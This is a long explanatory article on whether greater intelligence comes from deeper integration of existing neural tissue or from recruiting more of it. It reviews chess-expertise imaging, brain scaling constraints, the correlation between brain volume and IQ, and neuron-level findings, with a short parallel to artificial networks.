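# Does intelligence grow by deeper integration of a fixed neural substrate or by recruiting more of it?

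## What do integration and recruitment mean here?

When a person gets better at chess, the same neurons may be working together better, or more neurons may be taking part. Researchers consider the same two possibilities when they try to explain why one mind is more capable than another, whether they compare two adults, a child with the adult she becomes, or a human with an elephant. Both possibilities also apply to artificial neural networks, which engineers can improve by making them bigger or by making better use of the size they have.

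The substrate is the physical material that does the thinking: neurons and their connections in a brain, parameters and processors in an artificial network. Integration is how well the parts of a given substrate exchange and combine information. Recruitment means using more substrate.

Chess suits the question because Elo ratings measure each player's strength. In *It Takes Two*, Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011) scanned eight experts (average rating 2130) and eight hobby players with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. The players saw a nine-square board with a white king and one black piece. In one task they identified the piece as a rook or a knight, in another they judged whether it gave check, and in a control task they told squares from diamonds. The experts were faster at spotting check but no faster with the shapes. Both groups used areas at the side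 of the left hemisphere to a similar extent. Only the experts also used the matching areas on the right, which in the hobby players were about as active for chess as for plain shapes.

The team had proposed beforehand that expertise could either change how hard the same areas work or bring in additional ones. They interpreted the result as evidence that experts use additional areas and process the board differently. The experts mostly looked at the centre of the board and seemed to take in both pieces at once, while the hobby players looked directly at the pieces. Bilalić (2018), in *The Double Take of Expertise*, later called this use of additional areas "neural expansion" and contrasted it with the neural-efficiency hypothesis, which holds that experts need less of the brain for the same task. However, the sample was small, with sixteen players, and the eye tracker worked for only eleven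 of them.

A later study found something that looks more like better use of the same tissue. Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025), in *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, scanned 20 experts and 20 novices who judged whether each chess position was more advantageous than the one before. Instead of asking how active a region was, they asked how its pattern of activity differed across 40 positions. In both groups, positions that looked alike produced similar patterns. In the experts the patterns also sorted more strongly by strategy and by whether the position was checkmate. The team then measured how many independent directions the patterns varied in, using the participation ratio:

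(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. With 40 positions there are at most 39 directions, so the ratio ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one direction, to 39, when it is spread evenly over all of them. The ratio was lower in experts in most regions.

Noisy data would also raise the ratio, which might make novices look less compact than they are. But the two groups matched on the purely visual comparison, which is evidence against the novices' scans simply being worse. A fuller preprint on chess experts, *Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain*, sums up the finding as an expert brain that "packs more into less". It also describes a shift in processing from sensory areas to frontal and parietal networks, so even here some of the change is in which tissue is used.

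### Neurons, and what scanners can see of them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them on along a fibre called an axon. The signal passes to the next cell at a synapse. Most of the brain's information processing happens in the cortex, its folded outer layer, according to *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS). The cortex looks grey because its neurons lack myelin, the fatty insulation that wraps many axons elsewhere and speeds their signals. White matter is the mass of insulated fibres that connects distant parts of the brain.

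Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives the usual totals of 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. The neuron figure is less certain than it looks. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced it to four male brains, found one other study, of five female brains, and concluded that the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. In the five female brains, weight did not predict neuron count. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had about 72 billion neurons, while one of 1,386 grams had 62 billion. Five brains are too few to show how size and neuron count are related in people generally, but they give a reason not to treat brain volume as a neuron count.

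Nobody can count the neurons in a living person, so most of the human evidence comes from three kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), each of which measures a proxy.

Structural MRI takes a still picture of brain tissue, from which software calculates grey matter volume and cortical thickness. *A Brain Imaging Study on the Association Between Chess Expertise and Visual* (Hao, Chang and Li, 2026) used it to compare nine expert and eleven novice chess players aged 10 to 15, and found differences in both measures. The paper rightly calls these differences "non-causal", since one round of scans cannot show whether chess changed the children's brains or whether children with such brains took to chess. A thicker cortex also does not necessarily contain more neurons, because synapses, support cells and blood vessels take up room too.

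Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity over seconds. When a region works harder, fresh blood brings in oxygen faster than the tissue uses it, and the scanner detects the surplus in small blocks called voxels. According to *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a voxel is about the size of a grain of rice, and a typical brain contains about 150,000 of them. That works out to roughly half a million neurons per voxel. A stronger signal may therefore mean that more neurons in the voxel fired or that the same ones fired faster, and fMRI alone cannot distinguish between the two.

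The fMRI signal can also mislead about whether activity rose or fell. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) compared the signal with estimated oxygen use in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed during a task, oxygen use moved the opposite way. The true share is probably lower, because estimates for single voxels are noisy. In averages over larger areas during mental arithmetic, blood flow rose 6.5% and oxygen use rose 3.1% where the signal rose, but neither clearly fell where the signal fell. A finding that experts activate an extra region is therefore more reliable than a finding that a region became less active.

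Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water, which travels more easily along a fibre than across it. Software estimates fibre paths, called streamlines, from the directions of this movement, then uses them to build a connectome, a map of the connections between regions. Researchers count the streamlines between two regions and measure fractional anisotropy and mean diffusivity along them. Fractional anisotropy is higher where the fibres are more aligned. Mean diffusivity is how freely water moves overall, and a low value suggests intact tissue. *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain*, a review of imaging studies of professionals, lists differences in several long white-matter tracts of chess players.

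### General intelligence and correlation

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor behind this general intelligence, or *g*, and estimate it from tests of abilities such as reasoning, memory and speed. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026), which analysed brain scans and test scores from 38,824 people, reports that *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in overall performance.

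A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two variables go together on a scale from -1 to 1. Its square is the proportion of variance they share. For example, total brain volume and *g* correlate at about 0.3, so they share about 9% of their variance.

*g* describes how people differ from one another. It does not describe how a single person improves, and tests designed for humans cannot rank other animals, such as elephants. *g* is also different from skill. Bilalić's experts had no advantage with the squares and diamonds, so their knowledge of chess set them apart in that experiment. Evidence about experts is relevant to intelligence only to the extent that skills and general ability grow in similar ways, which is an open question.

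### Three kinds of recruitment

Integration can change slowly or quickly. Over months or years, connections can strengthen, weaken or gain insulation. Within seconds, regions can coordinate their activity more or less closely without any change in their wiring.

Recruitment covers three different claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Recruitment by number means having more neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* estimates that the average human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and cites three studies in which counts varied between individuals by 100% or more.

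Recruitment by engagement means that more of the existing neurons are active at once. The experts' right-hemisphere activity is an example, though fMRI shows which regions are active, not which individual cells.

Recruitment by assignment means that more cortex serves a given function. Chess again offers a possible example. *Neural correlates of chess expertise* (Williams, Palace and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 imaging studies. In one of them, the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex best known for its response to faces, reacted more strongly to chess positions in experts than in non-players. This would count as assignment whether or not the patch now does less for faces, because a function can gain cortex by taking it from another function or by sharing it.

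The three measures can give different results for the same region. The junction of the right occipital and temporal lobes was more active in Bilalić's chess experts, so chess seems to use more brain by the engagement measure. But in another study that Williams and colleagues review, experts had less grey matter at the occipito-temporal junction than controls did, so chess seems to use less brain by the volume measure.

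### Four timescales

Evolution can change how many neurons a species has, where they sit and how they connect. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The rest of the brain had only about 6 billion, far fewer than the 16 billion in the human cortex alone. So even on this timescale, "more neurons" is too vague unless we specify where they are.

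Most of the cortex's neurons exist at birth. The large changes during childhood are in their connections, as synapses form and disappear and myelin spreads.

The number of neurons in an adult's cortex stays nearly fixed over months and years of practice. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews several cortical neuron counts, including two that found no decline with age and one that found a loss of about 10%. An adult who takes up chess can hardly improve by growing a bigger cortex. That leaves changing synapses, reassigning cortex, or engaging more of it during play.

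A single task lasts seconds or minutes, which is too short for large-scale rewiring, but engagement and coordination can still vary. In *Distinct brain network organizations between club players and novices under different difficulty*, Leong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) shone near-infrared light through the scalp to track blood oxygen while 20 club players and 20 novices played three-minute games against a chess program. The paths linking regions of the players' functional networks were shorter against the program's stronger setting than against its weaker one, which is a sign of closer integration. This result is tentative because it appeared over only part of the range of cut-offs the team used to decide which links to count.

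The answer could thus differ by timescale, even for one chess player's brain. It has a large cortex because human ancestors evolved more cortical neurons, which is recruitment by number. Its long-distance connections improved as the player grew up, which is integration. Years of practice recruited areas in the right hemisphere and made the patterns of activity more compact, which is a mixture of the two. During a single hard game, its regions may coordinate more tightly than during an easy one, without any new tissue.

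### Telling the two routes apart

A brain can both recruit more tissue and integrate it more deeply. New neurons are useless until they connect, and a region that joins a task has to exchange information with the regions already at work. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the experts' two hemispheres interact. If so, recruiting the right hemisphere and integrating it with the left are two parts of one change. Williams and colleagues describe a similar mixture in experts whose thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, was smaller but had stronger functional connections to frontal and parietal areas.

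The accounts do predict different things once one of the two factors stays constant.

| Held constant | If integration does the work | If recruitment does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size or number of neurons | Better-connected brains still perform better | Better connections bring little or no advantage |
| Quality of connections | Extra neurons bring little or no advantage | Brains with more neurons still perform better |
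| The task, while skill grows | The active area stays the same or shrinks, and its activity carries more useful information | The active or assigned area grows, and disturbing the added part harms performance |

Pure cases are unlikely, and the useful result is usually how much of an effect remains after correction. Buchanan and colleagues give a worked example for the first row. Streamline count was associated with *g*, but it also tracked total brain volume closely (*r* = 0.80), so the association might have reflected brain size. After a correction for regional volume, the average association between a region's connections and *g* fell from 0.10 to 0.03 (standard deviations of *g* per standard deviation of connectivity). They treat the correction with caution because a bigger brain may have more wiring capacity, which a correction for volume also removes. Fractional anisotropy and mean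 diffusivity were barely correlated with volume (|*r*| < 0.10), and both were still associated with *g*. These associations are cleaner evidence that integration contributes something apart from size, though they are small.

The evidence so far for the third row depends on the skill. In table tennis, the pattern is the opposite of the one in chess. *Increased Cortical Activity in Novices Compared to Experts During Table Tennis* found more activity in novices across sensory and motor areas. Activity alone does not show that a region helps. Bilalić and colleagues propose a stronger test using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which magnetic pulses through the skull briefly excite or inhibit a chosen area. If the right-hemisphere areas contribute to expert play, inhibiting them should slow the experts but have little effect on the hobby players.

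### The same terms for artificial networks

In an artificial neural network, the closest equivalent to the strength of a synapse is a parameter, an adjustable number. A network may have billions of them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to set the parameters, and inference compute is the number the trained model uses to answer. Adding parameters is recruitment by number, while training the same parameters for longer is closer to integration. Inference compute does not fit either term neatly, because a model that works longer on a question reuses its existing parameters, but one that makes many attempts in parallel may also use more processors.

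## What limits a brain that adds neurons or connections?

A brain that adds neurons has to connect them, and the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of neurons. Suppose a cortex has 1 billion neurons, each with 10,000 synapses that all go to different cells. Each neuron then connects directly to 1 in 100,000 of the others. If the cortex grows to 10 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, each neuron connects directly to only 1 in a million. Restoring the old fraction takes ten times as many synapses per neuron, and with ten times as many neurons, the total number of synapses rises a hundredfold.

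| Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Share of other neurons reached | Total synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 trillion |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 trillion |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 trillion |

Neurons can still reach each other in a few steps when each connects to a smaller fraction of the others. If each neuron had 10,000 synapses onto random targets, a signal could reach up to 100 million neurons in two steps and up to a trillion in three, so the smaller and the larger cortex would both need three steps. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, estimated that across mammals the percentage of neurons each neuron connects to falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of grey matter volume. On this estimate, ten times as much grey matter would cut the percentage by a little over half,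 but the number of steps between neurons would stay at about two.

### The space that wiring takes up

Longer connections also need more room. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared mammals of very different sizes and found that white matter volume grows with grey matter volume raised to the power of about 1.23. A brain with ten times as much grey matter would therefore have about 17 times as much white matter (10^1.23). If the smaller brain had four parts grey matter to one part white, the larger one would have 40 parts to 17, and the white share would rise from 20% to about 30%.

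They explained the exponent by geometry. If every patch of cortex sends out the same total cross-section of long fibres, that cross-section grows in proportion to the cortex. The fibres also get longer as the brain gets wider, and width grows with the cube root of volume. Together these give an exponent of 1 + 1/3. The observed exponent is slightly lower because larger brains have a thicker cortex, and so less cortical surface for their volume.

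Mota and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, found that no single relation between white and grey matter fits all the mammalian groups they examined, so the law is less universal than it first seemed. According to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, cortical volume grows with the number of cortical neurons to the power of 1.65 in rodents but only 0.97 in primates. Ten times as many neurons would make a rodent's cortex about 45 times larger and a primate's about nine times larger. Within the primates, white matter still outgrows grey. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reports an exponent of 1.18 for white matter relative to grey across 18 monkeys and apes, with a margin of error that includes 1.23. At 1.18, ten times as much grey matter comes with about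 15 times as much white.

Even this extra wiring does not keep regions as well connected in larger brains. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 primate species whose brains span a 350-fold range in size. The team divided each cortex into 100 regions and used diffusion MRI to trace the fibres between them. Larger brains had a smaller share of the possible links, and long-range links were particularly sparse. Even when the team equalised the share of links across species, larger brains had longer paths between regions and tighter clusters of neighbouring regions. These results are less favourable than Changizi's, though he estimated steps between neurons, not regions. The sample was also small, with only one postmortem brain for each of seven species.

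### Conduction delay

Signals take time to travel, which limits how much a brain can integrate within a moment of thought. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, calculated the delays in a network where every neuron runs close enough to every other to form a synapse. The number of these contacts and the network's volume both grow with the square of the number of neurons, *n*, so the network's width and the delay grow as *n*^(2/3). Thicker fibres would not solve the problem, because they push the neurons further apart, while signal speed in local wiring rises only with about the square root of a fibre's diameter.

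If the longest tolerable delay is a millisecond, about the duration of a nerve impulse, the largest network of this kind can have roughly 10,000 neurons. That is about as many as in a cortical column, a narrow cylinder of cortex running from its surface to the white matter. A human cortex wired in this way would have delays of several seconds.

Real brains avoid such delays by connecting neurons densely to their neighbours and sparsely to distant areas. Wen and Chklovskii modelled the distant links as one long, insulated fibre per neuron and estimated a delay of about 20 milliseconds for the human cortex and 0.6 milliseconds for the mouse's, though these figures could be off by a factor of ten or so. In this model the delay grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so sparse wiring makes a large brain workable but still slower than a small one. Thick long-distance fibres running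 through the local circuits would also push neighbouring neurons apart and slow the signals between them, which could explain why white matter is separate from grey.

Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, used measured fibre widths to estimate how long signals take to travel between the two hemispheres. Most fibres in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the hemispheres, are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A signal travelling through an average insulated fibre between the human temporal lobes would take over 25 milliseconds each way. One crossing may not matter, but five round trips would add more than a quarter of a second to a computation. They conjectured that fast, detailed computations therefore gather in one hemisphere and that tasks with overlapping needs cluster together, making the hemispheres specialised. They predicted a high degree of specialisation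 in elephants and whales too.

The primate comparison gives this some support. Ardesch and colleagues found that the wiring of matching areas in the left and right hemispheres differed more in larger brains. But differences in wiring do not show that the hemispheres do different jobs or that delay is the cause. Delay should also matter less for slower tasks, such as judging a chess position, where two or three crossings between the hemispheres would add less than a tenth of a second.

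### Energy

Every neuron also needs energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in three rodent and three primate species, including humans. The number of neurons varied more than a thousandfold, but glucose use per neuron varied by only about 40%. On average, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. A billion cortical neurons use about 15.5, at least ten times as much as the same number of neurons in the cerebellum. At that rate, doubling the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would require about 250 more kilocalories a day.

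Energy use grows more slowly than brain volume. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, calculated that a brain 100 times larger uses about 50 times as much energy. The two results are compatible because larger brains tend to have fewer neurons per gram. The adult human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy, and at age four or five it uses over 65%, according to Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

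A fixed energy supply per neuron also makes it harder to add connections. Signalling at synapses accounts for 80–90% of the cortex's glucose use, according to figures Herculano-Houzel cites. If each neuron had ten times as many synapses, as in the last row of the table, either the neuron would need more energy or each synapse would have to run on about a tenth as much. Six species are a small sample, but they suggest that adding this many synapses would take far more energy.

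### The best size for learning

Even with unlimited space and energy, a larger network might not learn better. In *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, Raman and O'Leary (2018) trained simulated networks of different sizes on the same task. A small network with random, fixed connections generated the task, so even the smallest learner could in principle master it. Larger networks still learned faster and ended with smaller errors, as long as their synapses were perfectly reliable. When each synapse also fluctuated slightly at random, extra size helped only up to a point, beyond which networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

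Extra synapses help because they smooth out the relation between synaptic strengths and errors. Raman and O'Leary compare learning to walking down a mountain with only occasional estimates of the slope underfoot, which is easier when the slope is even. To see why the benefit ends, they split the rate at which synapses change into three parts:

(rate of change)² = γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃²*N*/*T*

*N* is the number of synapses and *T* is the time between rounds of feedback. γ₁ is the change that reduces errors. γ₂ is change across the network that does not help with the task, for example because the feedback was inaccurate or the brain was also learning something else. γ₃ is the random noise in each synapse. A larger network spreads γ₂ over more synapses, so its harm shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. But every new synapse adds its own noise, so the noise term keeps growing.

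When γ₂ is much larger than γ₁, their formula for the best number of synapses reduces to approximately

*N* ≈ *T*γ₂²/γ₃²

Doubling the noise in each synapse therefore cuts the best size to a quarter. Without noise there is no upper limit, so the result does not apply to artificial networks, whose stored parameters do not fluctuate by themselves. In the full formula, the best size also increases with task complexity.

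Apparently redundant connections are useful in a network below the best size. This may be why cortical neurons often make several synapses onto the same cell, even though they then reach fewer cells. Raman and O'Leary also note that several developmental disorders combine unusually dense connections with learning difficulties. That fits the theory, but the disorders could impair learning in many other ways.

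The result assumes that the task stays fixed, that the network learns by following the local slope of its errors, that the noise is independent from one synapse to the next, and that the other two kinds of change, γ₁ and γ₂, do not grow with the network. The simulated networks passed signals in only one direction, while cortical circuits have many loops. The analysis also leaves out energy, space and delay, and it measures performance on one task, so it does not count the benefit of being able to learn more tasks. Raman and O'Leary suggest that synaptic noise may limit overall brain size, but the result does not support a claim that broad, because a brain could add separate circuits for separate tasks without enlarging any one of them. They also lack the noise measurements needed to calculate the best size for any real brain.

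By contrast, the simulated networks in *Learning to represent signals spike by spike* became more accurate and more robust as neurons were added. They learned to represent simple signals through brief pulses like those of real neurons. In *Noise in Neurons and Synapses Enables Reliable Associative Memory Storage*, Zhang, Zhang and Stepanyants (2021) found that noise can even make memory more reliable in a model of local cortical circuits. However, they studied errors in the signals that neurons send and receive, while Raman and O'Leary's noise alters the strengths of synapses. Whether there is a best network size therefore depends on which kind of noise dominates in real brains.

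### The limits of a fixed network

A brain that keeps the same neurons and synapses avoids the drawbacks of growth, but its storage is finite. A synapse whose strength can take 16 distinguishable values holds at most four bits of information, however well the network is organised. In *Optimal learning with excitatory and inhibitory synapses*, Ingrosso (2020) calculated that a model learning to associate input signals with output signals could store at most 0.5 associations per synapse, whatever its mix of excitatory and inhibitory synapses. By that measure, a neuron with 10,000 synapses could learn about 5,000 associations.

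This does not translate into a number of facts or skills that a person can learn. A brain can also save space by storing what many cases have in common. The compact activity patterns that Costantino and colleagues found in chess experts may be an example. But compression only helps where cases have something in common.

A fixed network must also preserve what it has already learned. Raman and O'Leary write in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* that synapses in many brain circuits change substantially within hours to days, and that most of this change occurs without any learning. Some of the brain's capacity to adjust synapses may therefore go into repairing old memories, leaving less for new ones.

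Skills that share neurons can also interfere with each other. Suppose one skill works best when a synapse has a strength of 0.8 and another when it has a strength of 0.2. A strength of 0.5 is off by 0.3 for both, and practising either skill moves the synapse further from the best strength for the other. Raman and O'Leary's model of learning includes this interference in γ₂, because learning an unrelated task disturbs synapses that the first task uses. A given amount of disturbance does less harm as synapses are added, so recruiting more synapses can ease this limit on integration.

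Sharing neurons also has advantages, because practicing one skill can improve another that needs similar connections. Giving each skill its own neurons would end both the interference and this benefit. In an adult, those neurons would also have to come from some other function.

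## Do people with larger brains score higher on intelligence tests?

On average they do, but the relation is weak. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples, totaling more than 26,000 people who had taken an intelligence test and had a brain scan. In healthy people, brain volume and IQ correlated at 0.24.

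IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two thirds of people score within 15 points of the average. A brain one standard deviation larger therefore goes with a score about 3.6 points higher on average (0.24 × 15), and brain volume and IQ share about 6% of their variance. Among people with brains of the same size, the standard deviation would still be about 14.6 points. If we pick two people at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher score about 58% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

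### Why the estimates disagree

The first MRI study, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 20 men. Most later studies found weaker correlations. Pietschnig and colleagues showed that the correlations declined with year of publication, which often happens when small early studies are published because their results are striking. Published results in healthy people averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 0.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Two methods of adjusting for missing studies lowered the published average to 0.20 or 0.21.

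In *Brain volume and intelligence*, Gignac and Bates (2017) argued that the usual estimates of the correlation are too low. Some samples include patients whose illnesses affect their scores in different ways. In others, such as those made up entirely of university students, scores vary less than in the population, which shrinks the correlation. In a simulation they cite, a true correlation of 0.30 came out as about 0.26 when the spread of scores was 10% too small. Short tests also measure *g* poorly. They rated a measure as excellent if it had at least nine subtests, covered three or more kinds of ability and took at least 40 minutes.

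Gignac and Bates applied these standards to 32 samples of healthy adults from an earlier meta-analysis by Pietschnig's group. After correction for narrow ranges, *Brain volume and intelligence* reports correlations of 0.23 for fair tests, 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent ones. They concluded that the best estimate is about 0.40, which would mean six IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume.

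The two teams are partly estimating different things. An average of uncorrected results shows what a researcher can expect to find with a typical test. Gignac and Bates wanted the correlation between brain volume and *g* itself, which matters more for whether extra tissue makes a brain more capable. But their figure rests on only 565 people who took excellent tests, and the larger dataset does not support it. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 combinations of defensible choices about which samples to include and how to analyse them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and Gignac and Bates's choices gave 0.34. The correlation also did not rise consistently with test quality. Without corrections, it was 0.31 for excellent tests, 0.19 for good ones and 0.33 for fair ones, although only seven samples used fair tests. A correlation of about 0.3 with *g* seems more likely than 0.4.

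A single large study avoids some of these problems. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) used data from UK Biobank, a health project that recruited about half a million British adults. They registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a method after seeing which one gave the strongest result. In 13,608 people over 40, total brain volume and reasoning scores correlated at 0.19 after adjustments for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a test score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two points on an IQ scale.

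The test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and people's scores on different occasions correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Correcting for this unreliability raises the estimate to about 0.25. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes a later analysis of 18,426 UK Biobank participants that found 0.276. That analysis drew on the same pool of volunteers, so it is not independent confirmation. These volunteers were also better off than average and almost all of European descent.

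Nave and colleagues also measured parts of the brain separately. Grey matter volume had the strongest relation to reasoning (0.13), followed by white matter (0.06) and the fluid in and around the brain (0.05). So the link with brain volume does not come mainly from white matter, the long-distance wiring that takes up so much room in large brains. The result for fluid is odd, because fluid does not process information. One possible explanation is that brains shrink with age but skulls do not, so the amount of fluid in older people partly reflects how large their brains used to be.

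### Does a larger brain cause higher scores?

Better nutrition or schooling could in principle raise both brain volume and test scores. Comparing siblings removes much of the effect of family background, because they grow up in the same household. In 2000 Thomas Schoenemann and colleagues compared 36 pairs of sisters and found that the sister with the larger brain did not tend to score higher on general ability. However, a study that small could easily miss a true correlation of 0.2 or even 0.3. In 2019 James Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with about a thousand members of the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study that includes many twins and siblings. They found a correlation of about 0.18 within families, after correcting for measurement error. That is lower than most corrected estimates for unrelated people, so family background may explain part of the relation,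 but probably not all of it.

Siblings differ in their genes as well as in their brains, so the sibling result doesn't show whether volume itself matters. *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development* reports that genetic differences accounted for about 90% of the variation in total brain volume among 258 Dutch twins and siblings. Nave and colleagues cite a genetic correlation of about 0.3 between brain anatomy and cognitive performance, so the genetic influences on the two overlap modestly. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* also reports genes associated with both traits.

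Mendelian randomization uses genetic data as a natural experiment. Children inherit a random selection of their parents' gene variants, so researchers can test whether variants that enlarge the head also go with higher intelligence test scores. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* found that variants for a larger head in infancy did go with higher scores. Variants for greater birth weight or length showed no such effect, which suggests that brain growth matters more than body growth.

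The method assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through head size. A variant that enlarges neurons could violate this assumption by increasing brain size and also changing how each neuron works. Parents also carry the variants they pass on, and those variants may influence the home they provide in ways that affect their children's scores. The genetic evidence therefore makes it likely that something about early brain growth raises later scores, but it does not show that the extra volume is the cause. It concerns differences that arise during development, not the effects of practice in adults.

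### Men and women

Men have larger brains than women on average, but any difference in general intelligence is very small. In Nave and colleagues' sample, sex and brain volume correlated at 0.62, which means men's brains were on average about 1.6 within-sex standard deviations larger than women's. Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between brain volume and IQ in both healthy men and healthy women. If volume differences between the sexes had the same effect on IQ as differences within each sex, men would score about six points higher on average (1.6 × 0.26 × 15), but any observed difference is much smaller.

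Something must therefore offset the difference in volume, or part of that difference must be unrelated to test scores. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features of the brain compensate, and mention that women have a thicker cortex. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* proposes a combination of structure, function and connectivity. But nobody has shown that these features account for the missing six points.

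Another possible explanation is that men have larger brains partly because they have larger bodies, and that part of the volume may add nothing to intelligence. However, body size does not explain the general relation between volume and scores. When Nave and colleagues left height out of their analysis, the correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Whatever the explanation, the same amount of extra volume can go with higher scores in one comparison and not in another, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that more tissue means more intelligence.

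### What a larger brain contains

Pietschnig and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons is unlikely to explain differences in intelligence, because brain volume correlates so weakly with test scores (0.24). That conclusion is too strong, since volume is a poor guide to neuron count. If volume and neuron count correlated at 0.6, and volume were related to scores only because larger brains have more neurons, then neuron count and scores would correlate at 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.40. The number of connections could also be more strongly related to scores than volume is, because larger brains have more connections too.

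Surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach diseased tissue deep in the brain, which gives researchers a rare chance to look at the cells directly. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, collected such tissue from the temporal lobes of 46 patients with epilepsy or tumours who had also taken IQ tests. They traced the dendrites of 72 pyramidal neurons, the main type of neuron in the cortex, from 25 of the patients. The total length of a neuron's dendrites correlated with the patient's IQ (0.51) and with cortical thickness (0.50).

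A longer dendrite has more room for synapses, and it may also make the neuron faster. When a neuron starts to fire, large dendrites draw current away from the point where the impulse begins, which makes the voltage there change more quickly. In computer models built from the traced cells, neurons with the longest dendrites could time their impulses to inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, compared with about 200 for those with short dendrites.

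Recordings from living tissue partly supported this. The first impulse rose equally fast in patients with IQs above and below 100. When neurons fired 20 to 40 times a second, later impulses rose at 84% of the initial speed in the higher-IQ group and 74% in the lower. More connecting surface and faster signalling thus seem to go together, so a larger neuron provides more substrate and also combines information better.

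The sample had only 25 patients, so the correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.75. Half of the patients contributed no more than two traced neurons. Most of the patients were taking epilepsy drugs, although Goriounova and colleagues found no relation between the cell measurements and disease history.

In a follow-up from the same Amsterdam laboratory, *Expansion of cortical layers 2 and 3 in human left temporal cortex*, Heyer, Wilbers and colleagues studied tissue from 59 patients to examine what makes the cortex thicker. Patients with higher verbal IQs had thicker second and third layers in the left temporal lobe, but not in the right. In a separate group of 16 patients, thicker layers had larger neurons spaced further apart, but about the same number of neurons as thinner layers. The extra thickness therefore came from bigger cells rather than more cells,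 at least in this part of the brain. A brain could still have more neurons because its cortex covers a larger area. The journal version, *Verbal and General IQ Associate with Supragranular Layer Thickness and Cell Properties* (2022), again reports longer dendrites in patients with higher scores. No independent laboratory has yet confirmed the finding. The review *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* gives it some indirect support, reporting that genes linked to intelligence are especially active in pyramidal neurons.

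### Longer dendrites or sparser ones?

Brain scans of healthy people seem to show the opposite. *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* (Genç, Fraenz and colleagues, 2018) used a form of diffusion MRI that estimates how much of the tissue consists of dendrites and axons, and how widely their directions spread. Among 259 people, those with less dense fibres did slightly better on a reasoning test (*r* = -0.13), as did those whose fibres spread in fewer directions (*r* = -0.21). The pattern was the same in 498 participants in the Human Connectome Project (*r* = -0.10 and -0.15). In both samples, people with a larger cortex also scored higher (*r* ≈ 0.20).

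Genç and colleagues suggest that intelligent people's brains have more neurons but sparser, more orderly connections, which lets them reason with less brain activity. On this view, having more neurons and integrating them better would occur together. However, their scans did not count neurons or trace connections, so both claims are inferences.

The two sets of findings may not conflict. Goriounova and colleagues measured the length of dendrites per neuron, while Genç and colleagues estimated the share of the tissue that dendrites and axons fill. If each neuron had 20% more dendrite but each cubic millimetre held 30% fewer neurons, the total length of dendrite in that volume would be 16% lower (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). Heyer and colleagues found wider spacing where the neurons were larger. Wider spacing could explain the lower density of dendrites and axons, but not why these fibres would spread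 in fewer directions.

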